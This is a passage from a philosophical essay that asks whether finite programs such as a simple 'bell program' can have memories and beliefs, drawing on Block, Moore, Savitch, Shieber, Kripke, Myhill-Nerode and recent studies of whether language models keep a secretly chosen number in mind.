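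A looping machine would be harder to build than it sounds. If the interrogator has just said that her house is on fire, the machine can't go back to an opening pleasantry. The programmers can safely join two points in a conversation only if the person they are imitating would be in the same state at both. If they joined all such points, they would have one entry for each combination of state and possible input, and those entries are the rules of a finite automaton. The device would no longer be a table machine, because it would not need a separate reply for each history. It would therefore be much less obvious that the device had no mind.

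Block also described a machine with no time limit. Its programmers keep adding to its tapes while it runs, but they never see the interrogator's questions. Block denied that being able to run indefinitely would make this machine intelligent. If he was right, more time would not have given his original machine whatever it lacked.

### Continuous brains and brains that do not compute

A critic could reject the comparison with people by saying that the brain is not a finite automaton, because quantities such as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane vary continuously. The Bekenstein bound makes it doubtful that a brain has infinitely many distinguishable states. But even if it does, and a person therefore has infinitely many possible histories, the critic would still have to explain why continuity matters to belief. The mercury in a thermometer also seems to rise and fall continuously, and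 nobody thinks this gives the thermometer beliefs. And if engineers could round every voltage in Nora's brain to the thousandth decimal place, it would be odd to say that she had stopped wanting tea.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on brain processes that no computer could carry out. But if people have finitely many possible histories, a table machine could in principle reproduce their behaviour. Anything about people that is beyond computers must then lie in how they produce that behaviour.

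John Searle's objection that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding would apply equally to a program that ran forever and accepted infinitely many inputs. Block had a related doubt about a computer that controls a robot by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. The robot would act just as you would. A computer that could do this for an hour might be able to do it for a decade with the same equipment, because it would only have to keep solving the same equations. Block thought that the computer was not intelligent, though he admitted that he had not fully argued for this. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to doubt that programs think, but that reason does not depend on how many possible histories they have.

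### Learning

People learn throughout their lives, and a program can also learn during its run, even if its instructions never change. For example, suppose a program receives the same three inputs as the bell program and also runs for 10 steps. It keeps a number that starts at zero, goes up by one for each bell and goes down by one for each step with no input. If the number is above zero when the question comes, the program predicts that the next input will be a bell. Otherwise, it predicts no bell. This program learns from experience in a very modest way, because its past inputs affect its predictions.

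The predicting program has exactly as many possible histories as the bell program. A critic who thinks belief requires learning might accept that the predicting program learns and the bell program doesn't. The critic would then be distinguishing the programs by whether they learn, not by how many histories they have.

The critic might reply that only the stored number changes, while the rule for changing it stays the same. But the physical laws by which a person's brain changes also stay the same. If the critic wants the program's rules to change, a programmer can store them as data and let the program rewrite them. The modified program would have the same number of histories as the original, given the same inputs and time limit.

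Block said his machine lacked "richness" of processing. He suspected that learning had something to do with this richness, and wished he could say more about what it was.

### Swampman

A person's mental states also have a history that began before her first input. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend theories, known as *teleosemantics*, on which this history helps determine what a state represents. For example, a state in a frog's brain might represent food because similar states helped the frog's ancestors catch it. On these theories, people's beliefs have content partly because of a similar history.

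Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) gives an example of why the past might matter. Lightning destroys Davidson's body while he is standing in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree nearby into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson argued that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and does not mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson did not see how Swampman could be said to have any thoughts. In 1984, Millikan had already reached the same conclusion about an accidental copy of a person.

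Many philosophers find it hard to believe Davidson's claim that Swampman, a physical duplicate of him created by chance, would have no thoughts, since Swampman would find his way home as reliably as Davidson. But if Davidson was right, counting possible histories can't explain why he has thoughts and Swampman doesn't. The two have the same kind of brain and the same possible inputs, and they could have the same time left to live.

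A theory of this kind also wouldn't exclude programs simply because they are finite. Suppose a programmer writes a version of the bell program and includes the mark to record that the bell has rung. On another computer, a fault scrambles the memory and happens to produce exactly the same program. A defender of teleosemantics could say that the mark represents the bell in the programmer's version and nothing in the accidental one. She could also deny that either mark represents anything, if she thinks a programmer's intentions can't give a state the right kind of function. Either way, her reason would be the mark's origin, and it would be the same if both computers ran for ever.

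## When a finite system can be treated as an infinite one

Instead of comparing finite programs with people, their defender could argue that a large enough finite system is as good as an infinite one, so a program's limits aren't worth arguing about. Many programmers would sympathise. Har-Peled gives his students a mock proof that every program is a finite automaton: the universe has about 10^82 atoms, and each can store only finitely many bits, so the universe and everything in it have finitely many states. He then dismisses this as nonsense, telling students that theory oversimplifies the world so that people can think about it, and that they should reject statements that are correct but not useful.

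But "as good as infinite" is vague. It could mean that no test would reveal the system's limits, or that the system is simpler to describe without them. It could also mean that a table of the system's replies would be too big to build, so the system must work in some other way. These claims don't equally support the view that a finite program can have beliefs.

### What a finite test can show

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that, for any deterministic finite automaton and any finite set of experiments on it, other machines would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the original. This is because the rules a tester infers from her results could be all the rules of a small machine or only some of the rules of a larger one. Moore's proof appeared in *Automata Studies*, edited by McCarthy and Shannon. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*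 (Fields, 2012) quotes the result and applies it to quantum physics.

For example, suppose a forgetful program takes the same inputs as the bell program but loses track of a bell after nine steps. The program sets a counter to nine when the bell rings, then lowers it by one at each later step without a bell, stopping at zero. If the counter is above zero when a question arrives, the program answers yes. The counter has ten possible values, so this program has ten states, while the version of the bell program that makes a mark has two.

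In a run of 10 steps, the two programs always give the same answers, because no question can come more than nine steps after a bell. They can first differ at step 11, if a question comes then and the bell rang only at step 1. Only 512 of the 177,147 possible 11-step histories fit this description, so a tester who picked an 11-step history at random would almost certainly miss the difference.

Fields points out that tests can put a lower limit on the number of a machine's states but never an upper one. If a machine answers no to a question and later yes to the same question, it must have at least two states, but no series of answers could show that it has only two.

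A tester can do much better if she already knows that a deterministic machine has at most n states. If its answers ever differ from those of the two-state bell program, they will differ in some test of n + 1 steps or fewer. To show this, we can pool the states of both machines and group together those that no one-step test can tell apart, then regroup them using two-step tests, three-step tests and so on. Longer tests can only split the groups further, and once an extra step splits none of them, no later step will. The pool has at most n + 2 states, so the splitting ends within n + 1 steps.

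If the machine has room for only one bit of memory, n is 2 and it is enough to test the 27 histories of three steps. A machine that answers correctly in all 27, with a reset before each, will agree with the bell program for as long as it keeps working. So a finite test can sometimes show how a machine would behave in infinitely many histories. The method is impractical for much larger machines, though, since a thousand bits of memory would raise the limit to more than 10^301 steps.

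Moore's theorem concerns what a tester can find out, and two machines that she can't tell apart may still differ inside. If the operator always cuts the power after 10 steps, the bell program and the forgetful program will never give different answers, but an engineer who opened them would find a mark in one and a counter in the other. So the theorem doesn't show that a finite program can have beliefs just because no test can distinguish it from an infinite program that could have them. No test of 10 steps can distinguish the bell program from its table machine either, so anyone who makes this inference must also accept that the table machine can have beliefs, which McDermott would accept and Block would not.

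Fields argues that the engineer's knowledge is limited too, because she has also made only finitely many observations and might have overlooked a part of the device. But Fields adds that the theorem does not challenge the ordinary methods of science. Researchers can still propose and test a model of a system, as long as they don't assume the model has been proven complete. The same caution applies to a neuroscientist who studies a person's brain, so it gives no special reason to doubt claims about what programs believe.

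### An endless rule with a cut-off

Linguists often describe a language as an infinite set of sentences, although people have only ever encountered a finite number. One reason to do this, which Savitch gives in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*, is that the simplest description of a finite thing is often a description of an infinite thing with a limit added.

To make this precise, Savitch treats a language as a set of strings of symbols. He compares the smallest machine or grammar that describes a finite language exactly with one that describes an infinite extension of it. The two languages must contain exactly the same strings within a certain finite range. Without this condition, the set of all possible strings would nearly always have the smaller description. If an infinite extension that meets the condition has a smaller description than the finite language, Savitch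 calls the finite language *essentially infinite*.

One of his examples is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states can recognise this set because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If the strings may be at most n symbols long, a machine that accepts only those strings needs at least n + 1 states. With fewer, it would enter some state twice while reading a string of the maximum length. It would then also accept longer strings made by repeating the part it read between those two visits. For any limit of two symbols or more, the infinite set therefore needs a simpler machine than the finite one.

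In the bell program, the rule "answer yes if the bell has rung, and otherwise no" takes two states. To apply this rule for 10 steps and then fall silent by itself, the program would need 20 states: one at the start, one for the silence at the end, and two for each of the nine points in between, one with a mark and one without. For a lifetime of T steps, it would need 2T states. The actual bell program needs only two because it doesn't count its steps. The operator counts them, so "for 10 steps" describes her plan and not the program.

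Ignoring a limit doesn't always make things simpler. Savitch also considers strings made of some 0s and 1s, then the letter c, then the same 0s and 1s again. To check the second half, a finite automaton has to be in a different state for every possible first half. If the first half can have up to 10 symbols, there are 2,047 possibilities, including the empty one, and the automaton needs at least two states for each. Any automaton that handles these strings correctly and also accepts infinitely many longer ones needs at least as many states. Savitch calls such a language *essentially finite*.

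He proves that essentially infinite languages exist for any reasonable kind of grammar. Cutting off the infinite language generated by a grammar at longer and longer limits produces infinitely many different finite languages. Only finitely many grammars are as small as the original, so beyond some limit, every one of these finite languages must need a larger grammar than the infinite one does.

Whether a language is essentially infinite depends on the kind of grammar used to describe it. If the second half of each string is the first half written backwards, and the length limit is large enough, the language is essentially finite for finite automata but essentially infinite for context-free grammars, whose rules can place one phrase inside another. Savitch concludes that being essentially infinite seems to depend less on the underlying reality than on how we view the finite part of a language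 that we can perceive. He recommends the infinite description as a method, and offers it only as a possibility for human languages.

A short description of a system's answers can't show by itself how the system works. The bell program and its table machine give the same answers for 10 steps, so the shortest description of those answers is the same for both. But the bell program applies an endless rule until someone turns it off, while the table machine runs out of lines. A short description may still be a good reason to talk about a system in a certain way, but we need to know more than the system's answers to tell whether it contains anything that corresponds to the rule.

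### How fast a table grows

Knowing a finite system's size can be enough to justify treating it as infinite. The bell program's rules take up the same space however long it runs, but its table has a line for every possible history, so each extra step roughly triples the table's length. If the operator let the program run for 172 steps, which would take less than three minutes at one step per second, the table would have more lines than Har-Peled's estimate of the number of atoms in the universe.

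In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that such differences in growth deserve more attention from philosophers. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than a polynomial such as n^2, where n is the size of the problem, and inefficient if they grow exponentially, as 2^n does. Aaronson compares this difference to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits that the distinction is imperfect, because a method that took 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one that took n^10000. But he thinks it is more useful than the distinction between finite and infinite, which ignores differences people care about, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it.

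He applies this to conversation. People usually judge each other to be conscious within seconds, so he assumes, very generously, that nobody would need to exchange more than 10^20 bits before deciding. A table of replies to every possible conversation up to that length would be finite, so a finite automaton could give all the right replies. Therefore, no theorem about what computers can compute in principle could show that a computer must fail the Turing test.

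Someone who thinks, as Penrose does, that computers can't match human beings could instead claim that any program that passes the test must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as a table does. If this were true, no computer could simulate a human brain within the limits of the observable universe. Aaronson regards the claim as speculation without compelling evidence. He adds that even if it were true, mathematicians would have little hope of proving it at present, since they can't yet prove far better-defined conjectures about how much computation a problem needs.

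The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has calculated how long a table machine could keep up a conversation if it had to obey the laws of physics. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information. This comes to about 16.7 bits a second, so there are roughly 2^(16.7t) possible conversations of t seconds. For storage he allows one bit in every Planck volume, a tiny region about 10^-35 metres across. He lets the store fill a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years, his estimate of the size of the universe based on its age. If the machine needs at least one bit per conversation, the longest it can manage is

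t = log2(αr^3) / β,

where r is the radius of the store, α is the density of storage (including the constant for the volume of a sphere) and β is the 16.7 bits a second. The answer is 36.6 seconds.

If the universe were ten times older, the store could be a thousand times larger, but the conversation would last only 0.6 seconds longer. A store of either size would also be far too slow, because replies from its outer parts would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber allows only as much storage as signals can cross in the time available, the limit on the conversation falls to about 27 seconds, or 90 words. With a store one mile in radius and a more reasonable density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, it falls to 5.6 seconds.

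This doesn't refute Block, who needed his machine only to be logically possible, but it does change what we can learn about a real system by talking to it. Critics of the Turing test say that the right behaviour isn't enough for intelligence and that a system must meet further conditions. In a shorter article, Shieber argues that the test can show that a system meets them. If a device talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the interrogator chooses, we can tell without opening it that, in this universe, it can't be working from a complete table.

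The same reasoning works for small programs if one knows their length. A table machine has to store a separate answer for each history it can handle, and even a yes or no takes one bit. Suppose the bell program is 2,000 bits long. If it answers correctly in more than 2,000 histories that end in a question, it can't have stored a separate answer for each. There are 29,524 such histories of up to 10 steps, so a tester could rule out a table without looking inside the program. The test would not show which rule the program follows, since the forgetful program could also pass it.

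A program may also use a small table. The bell program has two states and three inputs, so its rules could be written as a six-line table in which it looks up its next move at every step. These six lines are enough for any number of steps because each line applies to many histories. The program still has to keep a mark to select the right line. So a device that uses lookup isn't necessarily a table machine in the sense that matters to the objection.

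Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, apply the argument from size to people. Human beings can pass the Turing test, but a table that could pass it would not fit in the universe, so the human mind is not such a table. They suggest that minds depend on compression, which means representing a lot of information in a much shorter form. They don't think compression is sufficient for a mind, since image files are compressed too. The bell program compresses in a very simple way, using one mark for all 28,501 histories in which it has to answer yes.

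### Block's reply about exponential growth

Exponential growth doesn't prove that a process is unintelligent. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that "averting" could mean avoiding exponential growth altogether or only postponing it until the task is finished. Human thought may only postpone it, as many AI programs do. A definition of intelligence that requires avoiding it altogether might therefore exclude people, while one that allows postponing it might include some version of Block's machine.

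Block suggested several ways to make his machine smaller. The test could limit the interrogator to Basic English, which has only 850 words. The programmers could also make the machine imitate a person who misreads questions, gets bored or rambles, and add conversational tricks to a fairly small set of stored replies. He admitted that these measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but thought they might postpone it for long enough.

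Shieber's figures make this seem optimistic. He assumes only 5 bits per word, while a free choice among 850 words carries nearly 10, so a smaller vocabulary would help only if it also made the conversation much more predictable. Tricks may save more space, but McDermott would not count a device that used them as a table machine, because its table would no longer be exhaustive.

Block is still right that exponential growth doesn't rule out thought. When a chess player considers every reply to each of her moves, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with how far ahead she looks. She stops after a few moves, but she is still thinking. The rate of growth is useful evidence of how a system works, but one still has to decide whether working that way counts as thinking.

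### Ignoring the limits on purpose

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing noted that most actual computers have finite memory, but he saw no theoretical difficulty in the idea of a computer with unlimited memory. Such a computer would have used only a finite part of its memory at any time, and one can imagine people adding more as it needed it. Treating a real computer as if its memory were unlimited is an *idealisation*, a description that deliberately ignores some real limits of a system.

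The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes speakers' *competence*, which is their knowledge of their language, from their *performance*, which also depends on things like memory and attention. As Block summarises Chomsky's view, our mechanisms for understanding language can deal with sentences of any length. In practice we can't, because we get distracted or bored, run out of memory or die, but Chomsky's idealisation treats these as interference.

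Linguists disagree about how far this applies to languages. *Just How Big Are Natural Languages* accepts that a large finite set of expressions would meet everyone's needs, since everyone has limited time and resources, but considers it appropriate to ask what people would need without those limits. *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* reports that most linguists who study syntax prefer the infinite view, although for a few languages, such as Dyirbal in Australia, only a finite description seems to make sense. An earlier chapter by Savitch, *Infinity is in the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that if a sentence has to fit in a speaker's memory, she can understand only finitely many sentences. But it adds that she might understand a sentence by processing it in pieces, without ever having all of it in memory. Similarly, the bell program never needs to store its whole history.

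Block considered this idea as an objection to his own argument. He "cheerfully" conceded that, if one ignores interference, people can probably converse for any length of time and that his machine can't. But he thought a behaviourist couldn't use this difference against him. To state the idealisation, one has to say what would happen if the person's language mechanisms had unlimited memory, she still wanted to reply sensibly, and her emotions never made her stop. That goes well beyond describing behaviour, because it distinguishes several parts of the mind and specifies how they interact.

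He added that the idealisation might not even make sense for people. Memory and language could be so closely connected that nobody could increase one without changing the other. Whether they are depends on how the brain works, so we can't settle the question by deciding to ignore a limit.

One can check this for simple programs. The version of the bell program that makes a mark needs no extra memory to continue after step 10. If the operator leaves the power on, the same two rules will apply. The version that records every input would eventually fill its memory, but its procedure for searching the record is separate from the record, so an engineer could add memory, as Turing imagined, without changing the procedure. The table machine has no line for any history of 11 steps, and nothing in it determines what a new line should contain. Someone could add lines that give correct answers or lines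 that always give the answer "no", and either would fit the existing table equally well.

So even during a 10-step run, it is true that the bell program would go on answering correctly if the operator let it run longer. This is a disposition, like the solubility of salt in a dry jar, and the program has it because of how it is built. Ignoring the time limit helps to describe the program because the limit is separate from the program's rules. If the rules included a counter that silenced the program after step 10, it would be a different program, and it would not keep answering past that step.

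### Kripke's objection

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt on this kind of claim. If you have never added numbers as large as 57, all your past answers fit both addition and "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Kripke asks what makes it true that you have always meant addition by "plus", and not quus.

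You might say that you were disposed to give the sum, and not 5, if asked about larger numbers. Kripke replied that your dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. It doesn't help to say that you would give the right answer with a much larger brain and a long enough life, because nobody knows what you would do in that case, and you might go mad.

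He thought the same was true of machines. Any actual machine is finite and can break down. If its wires melt and it gives a wrong answer, it was physically disposed to do that too. We call this a malfunction because we already have a view about which function the machine is supposed to compute. If that view comes from the designer's intentions, the same question arises about what the designer meant.

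The bell program is open to this objection. Suppose that, if left on, the part that holds its mark would wear out after a billion steps, and the program would then answer no to every question. Its dispositions would not fit the rule "answer yes if the bell has rung" in every possible history, but would fit a more complicated rule with an exception after a billion steps. Kripke would ask what makes this a program that follows the simple rule and breaks down, rather than one that follows the complicated rule correctly.

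Jerry Fodor replied in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that other sciences rely on idealisations of the same kind. The ideal gas laws describe perfectly elastic molecules and containers that nothing can leak through. Nobody knows everything that would happen if such things existed, but physicists can still use the laws. In Fodor's view, we can likewise say that a person would add correctly if memory were the only obstacle, without knowing everything that would happen to her if she had an enormous memory.

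In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Simon Blackburn argued that ordinary dispositions also cover infinitely many cases. One could strike a fragile glass at any of infinitely many places and times, and it is fragile even though nobody could try them all. This doesn't answer Kripke's further complaint that a disposition is a fact about what someone would do, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she ought to answer, even when she is disposed to make a mistake.

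Others look for the answer outside dispositions. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), held that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that this helps determine what people mean. On his view, addition is more natural than quus, so people whose behaviour fits both mean addition. This is a stronger claim than Savitch's, because Lewis thought naturalness was an objective feature of the world, while Savitch found that simplicity varies with the kind of grammar. Ruth Millikan appeals instead to biological purposes. She holds that a mechanism's purpose comes from its history, so it can have a purpose that it often fails to achieve.

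The inner workings of the two programs also give a partial answer. The forgetful program has a counter that changes at every step after a bell and eventually makes it answer no. Nothing in the bell program counts to a billion, and the wear on its memory doesn't affect how it handles a bell or a question until the memory fails. An engineer could find this difference at step 3, even if the operator is going to cut the power at step 10. Kripke could say that the engineer's description already treats wear as irrelevant to what the program computes. It does, but it also explains why replacing the worn memory would make the program answer as before.

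Even if none of these replies works, the objection doesn't support the critic of finite programs. Kripke's main example is a person who adds. If his argument shows that nothing determines which function a finite machine computes, it also shows that nothing about your finite dispositions determines that you mean addition by "plus". Anyone who still says that Nora can add, despite her limited lifespan, can't use the argument to show that a program lacks beliefs because its lifespan is limited.

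Anyone who argues that finite programs can have memories and beliefs should therefore rely on the argument from size. Moore's theorem limits what she can learn from tests, and Savitch's result shows only that an endless rule may be the simplest way to describe a program's answers. But a program too small to hold a separate reply for each history must treat many histories alike, and it needs some internal state that preserves what they have in common. That state is a definite candidate for a memory or a belief. The bell program has such a state from its first step, whether or not anyone pretends it will run for ever.

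## Memory: what a program keeps of its past

Whether the bell program's mark counts as a memory depends on which of at least three meanings of the word people use.

The weakest is *dependence on the past*. A thing has it if its present state would be different if its past had been different. The bell program has it, but so does a bent paper clip.

*Trace memory* is more demanding. In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that you remember an event only if you experienced it and the experience left something in you that now helps you represent the event. If Nora has forgotten her fifth birthday party but can describe it because her brother told her about it last week, she doesn't remember it. The paper also describes a man who paints a farmyard he thinks he has invented, but his parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher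 held that he is remembering the farmyard, though he doesn't believe that he is.

Martin and Deutscher saw that a causal link to a past experience isn't enough for remembering it. An accident might leave a man so suggestible that he accepts whatever people tell him about it. If they happen to tell him the truth, the accident has helped to cause his correct account, but he is only repeating what he heard. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the memory trace to be a *structural analogue* of the experience, as the groove in a record is of the music. The trace must have at least as many features as the person can recall details. More than forty years later, Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, still recommended Martin and Deutscher's paper to memory researchers, partly because it joins a causal account to a description of what remembering is like.

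*Recollection* means remembering an episode as part of one's own life. The introductory text *Memory* gives the example of recalling everything you did two days ago, which requires going back through the day in your mind. Knowing that there are 196 countries in the world doesn't require this. The painter has trace memory but not recollection.

The argument against finite programs works only if a table machine has no memory. This is most plausible for recollection, since hardly anyone would say that a device for looking up lines relives the ringing of a bell. But the bell program doesn't relive it either, and wouldn't even if it ran for ever. If memory is dependence on the past, the argument fails, because what the table machine does depends heavily on its past. The argument is harder to judge for trace memory.

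### How many states the bell program needs

In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out exactly how much of its past a machine must keep. Their theorem is about machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, but the same reasoning works for machines that answer at every step. A machine must be in different states after two histories if and only if some series of later inputs would require different answers.

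One half of this follows from the definition of a state. Histories that lead to the same state get the same answers to the same later inputs, so histories that require different answers must lead to different states. For the other half, we can group two histories together if they require the same answers to all possible later inputs. Two histories in the same group will still share a group after both receive the same further input, so a machine can work with one state for each group.

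After "nothing, bell" and after "bell, question, question", the correct answer to every later question is yes, so these two histories belong in the same group. After "nothing, nothing", the correct answer to a question asked next is no, so this history belongs in a different group. Every history of the bell program falls into one of these two groups, so the program needs two states, which is one bit of memory.

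A fixed window of recent inputs would not do the same job as one bit. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, call an agent *k-reactive* if its next action depends only on the last k steps. They studied such agents because an agent that uses its entire history may need too much memory to build. The correct answer is yes after a bell, eight empty steps and a question, but no after nine empty steps and a question. The last nine inputs are the same in both cases, so the window must cover all 10 steps. If the run had no end, no window would be long enough, though one bit would still suffice.

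The theorem applies to every deterministic machine that receives the same inputs and gives the same answers, including the table machine. Such a machine must have at least two states. So if memory is dependence on the past, equivalent systems are alike in having it, as step 4 of the argument requires, but step 3 is false.

### What the table machine keeps

The table machine needs far more than two states, because it has to keep its place in the tree of possible histories. Before each of the 10 steps it may have received anything from zero to nine inputs, so the number of possible places is

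1 + 3 + 9 + ... + 3^9 = 29,524.

Keeping track of one place among 29,524 takes 15 bits. The version of the bell program that stores every input in order has to distinguish the same number of records. The table therefore still depends on the past, and it holds more of the past than the mark does, though it does less computation with what it holds.

It is harder to say whether the table machine has trace memory. If an engineer moved it from the place for "nothing, bell, nothing" to the place for "nothing, nothing, nothing", its answer to the next question would change from yes to no. Its place therefore carries information about the bell and helps cause the answer, as the mark does in the bell program. The mark has only one feature, but that is enough because the program can report only that the bell has rung.

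Some table machines might meet Martin and Deutscher's demand for a structural analogue while others don't. Suppose the machine stores its place as a list of the branches it has taken. Each past input then corresponds to one part of the list. If the programmers had numbered the 29,524 places at random, the machine might store only "place 17,302". No part of that number would correspond to the bell, although anyone with a map of the table could work out when it rang. A critic could reasonably say that the randomly numbered machine has no trace of the bell. But that objection is about how the machine encodes its past, and it wouldn't apply to the bell program's mark.

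### A deadline inside the program

If the bell program stopped answering after step 10, it would need 20 states instead of two, as the comparison with endless rules showed. Myhill and Nerode's test explains why. Suppose one copy of the program has received three inputs and another has received four, with no bell in either case. If each is then asked seven more questions, the first will answer the seventh, at step 10, but the second will not, because it will have reached step 11. The two histories therefore need different states.

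The extra states keep track of time. Laurence and colleagues describe an "oblivious" agent, whose actions depend only on how long it has been running. Such an agent needs only a clock. The bell program with a built-in deadline needs both a clock and the mark, so the deadline increases the memory it needs, to five bits for its 20 states.

The program with the built-in deadline can do without memory only once it has given its last answer. From then on, no input can make the bell matter, so one state is enough for all histories. After nine steps, though, there is still one input to come, and if it is a question, the program needs to have kept the fact that the bell rang.

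A deadline that exists only in the operator's plans doesn't have even this effect. The mark stays where it is until the power goes.

### Memory without a notebook

A device could do without any memory of its own if it received the complete history with each new input. It could search the history for a bell, answer and keep nothing. In *Private memory confers no advantage*, Samuel Alexander compares two kinds of agent. Both can see every past input and every action they have taken, but one can also write notes to itself that its environment can't see. He proves that for any agent with private notes, there is an agent without them that produces each possible sequence of inputs and actions with the same probability in every environment.

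If the agent makes its notes by a deterministic rule, the proof is easy, because the other agent can work out from the history what the notes would have contained. It is harder if chance affects the notes. Alexander then has the agent without notes choose each action a, after a history h, with probability

P(h followed by a) / P(h),

where P(h) is the probability that the agent with notes would have taken the actions in h if it had received the inputs in h. (If that probability is zero, any fixed action will do.)

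For example, suppose an agent tosses a coin, secretly writes down "red" or "blue" depending on the result, and answers questions about the colour honestly. If someone asks "is it red?" twice, it says yes both times or no both times, each with probability 1/2. The agent without notes says yes to the first question with probability 1/2. If it said yes, it says yes to the second with probability (1/2) / (1/2) = 1, so it looks at its earlier answer and repeats it. No series of questions could tell the two agents apart, even though only the first had a colour before the questions began.

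Alexander's theorem therefore covers an agent's behaviour but not how the agent produces it. He points out that the agent without notes usually needs much more computation. To find the probabilities, it may have to consider a number of possible sets of notes that grows exponentially with the length of the history. Private memory may also make an agent easier to build. The proof doesn't cover environments that can simulate the agent.

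Both agents in the theorem also need their past. They receive a complete record of it, which something has to store. If they received only their latest input, as the bell program does, they would need private memory to answer correctly rather than guess.

### Is rereading a transcript remembering?

Most chatbots resemble the agent without notes because, as Hoel observed, they receive the whole conversation again at every turn. The conversation is part of the model's *context*, the text it can use when it produces a reply. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models as "stateless generators", because each call to the model starts afresh. If you tell a chatbot your name and it uses the name ten minutes later, it has usually reread your message.

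On Martin and Deutscher's account, this looks more like consulting a diary than remembering. They required the trace to be inside the person. If a man reads in his old diary that he once met a fox, and he has retained nothing else about the meeting, he is learning about it again rather than remembering it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* draws on a related point by the psychologist Donald Norman, that a written list replaces recalling something with the easier task of finding and recognising it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish the context from human working memory. Working memory selects and changes what it holds, while an ordinary context only stores material to be read.

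Other researchers are more willing to count outside records as memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if he always carries it and trusts what it says. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) groups a model's context with the paper that people use for long calculations. Someone who multiplies reliably with pencil and paper may fail without them, though she follows the same rules in both cases.

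In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), the computer scientist John Martin proposes a way to measure how much an agent gains from such aids. He calls an observation an *artifact* if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. If the bell switched on a lamp that stayed lit, the lamp would be an artifact of the bell, and a program that could see it would not need a mark. Martin trained simple learning agents of various sizes to find a goal on a grid, and in some runs they could see a path to it. For nearly every size he tried, an agent with the path did at least as well as some larger agent without it. On his definition, the smaller agent has moved part of its memory into its surroundings.

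The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the system. If "the chatbot" means the model alone, the transcript is outside it. If it also includes the software that stores the conversation, the transcript is part of the system's state. In the same way, the full record is part of one version of the bell program, which wouldn't forget if the record were moved to another disk.

How the record came about matters more. When your earlier message produced the text in the context, and that text now causes the reply, the whole system has a trace of what you said. But anyone can give a model a transcript of a conversation that never took place, and the model will continue it in the same way. It would then have a record of something that never happened, like someone with a forged diary. Even a genuine transcript isn't recollection, because reading that one said something is different from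 recalling that one said it.

### Thinking of a number

Researchers have tested whether language models can keep a fact in mind without stating it, using facts that don't appear in the transcript. Standard tests of working memory, such as asking whether an item matches one from three steps earlier, don't show whether a model can do this, because it can look back at the text.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then inserted a scripted reply saying that the model had done so, and asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with a separate conversation for each question and 200 trials of each. If a model has settled on a number and answers honestly, the proportions of yes answers to the ten questions must add up to 1. For 11 of the models,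 which answered no almost every time, the total was below 0.05.

One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which is much closer to 1. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials and to 6 in 20%. But the conversation before the question was the same in every trial, and a language model normally uses chance only to pick the words of its reply, so a number fixed in advance should have been the same each time. The total also rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Even a steady total of 1 wouldn't have shown that the model had a number in mind, because an agent could get that total by saying yes to each question one time in ten.

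Huang and colleagues' second test is weaker evidence. They told GPT-4o to think of an object and then asked it up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of trials. But the figure rose only to 27.5% when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so many of the contradictions must have had some cause other than the lack of a remembered object.

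In a third test, the models had to think of four numbers and follow a magician's instructions for copying, moving and discarding them. If the routine is done correctly, the number left at the end always equals one set aside earlier. The best score without written reasoning was 26%, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials. But the earlier replies were again scripted, so DeepSeek-R1 could have invented the numbers at the end and worked through the whole routine in writing. Its success therefore doesn't show that it had kept four numbers in mind.

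In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers and asked it to secretly choose one, which a second model then tried to guess. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so that the question would not affect the game. GPT-4o's reply changed on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. But a third model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers during the game, so anyone who saw only the game would have thought that GPT-4o had a number in mind.

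Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its replies to the copied question close to its first reply. Training reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but it didn't make the model a better player, since the judge still found a contradiction in every game.

### Private notes and split conversations

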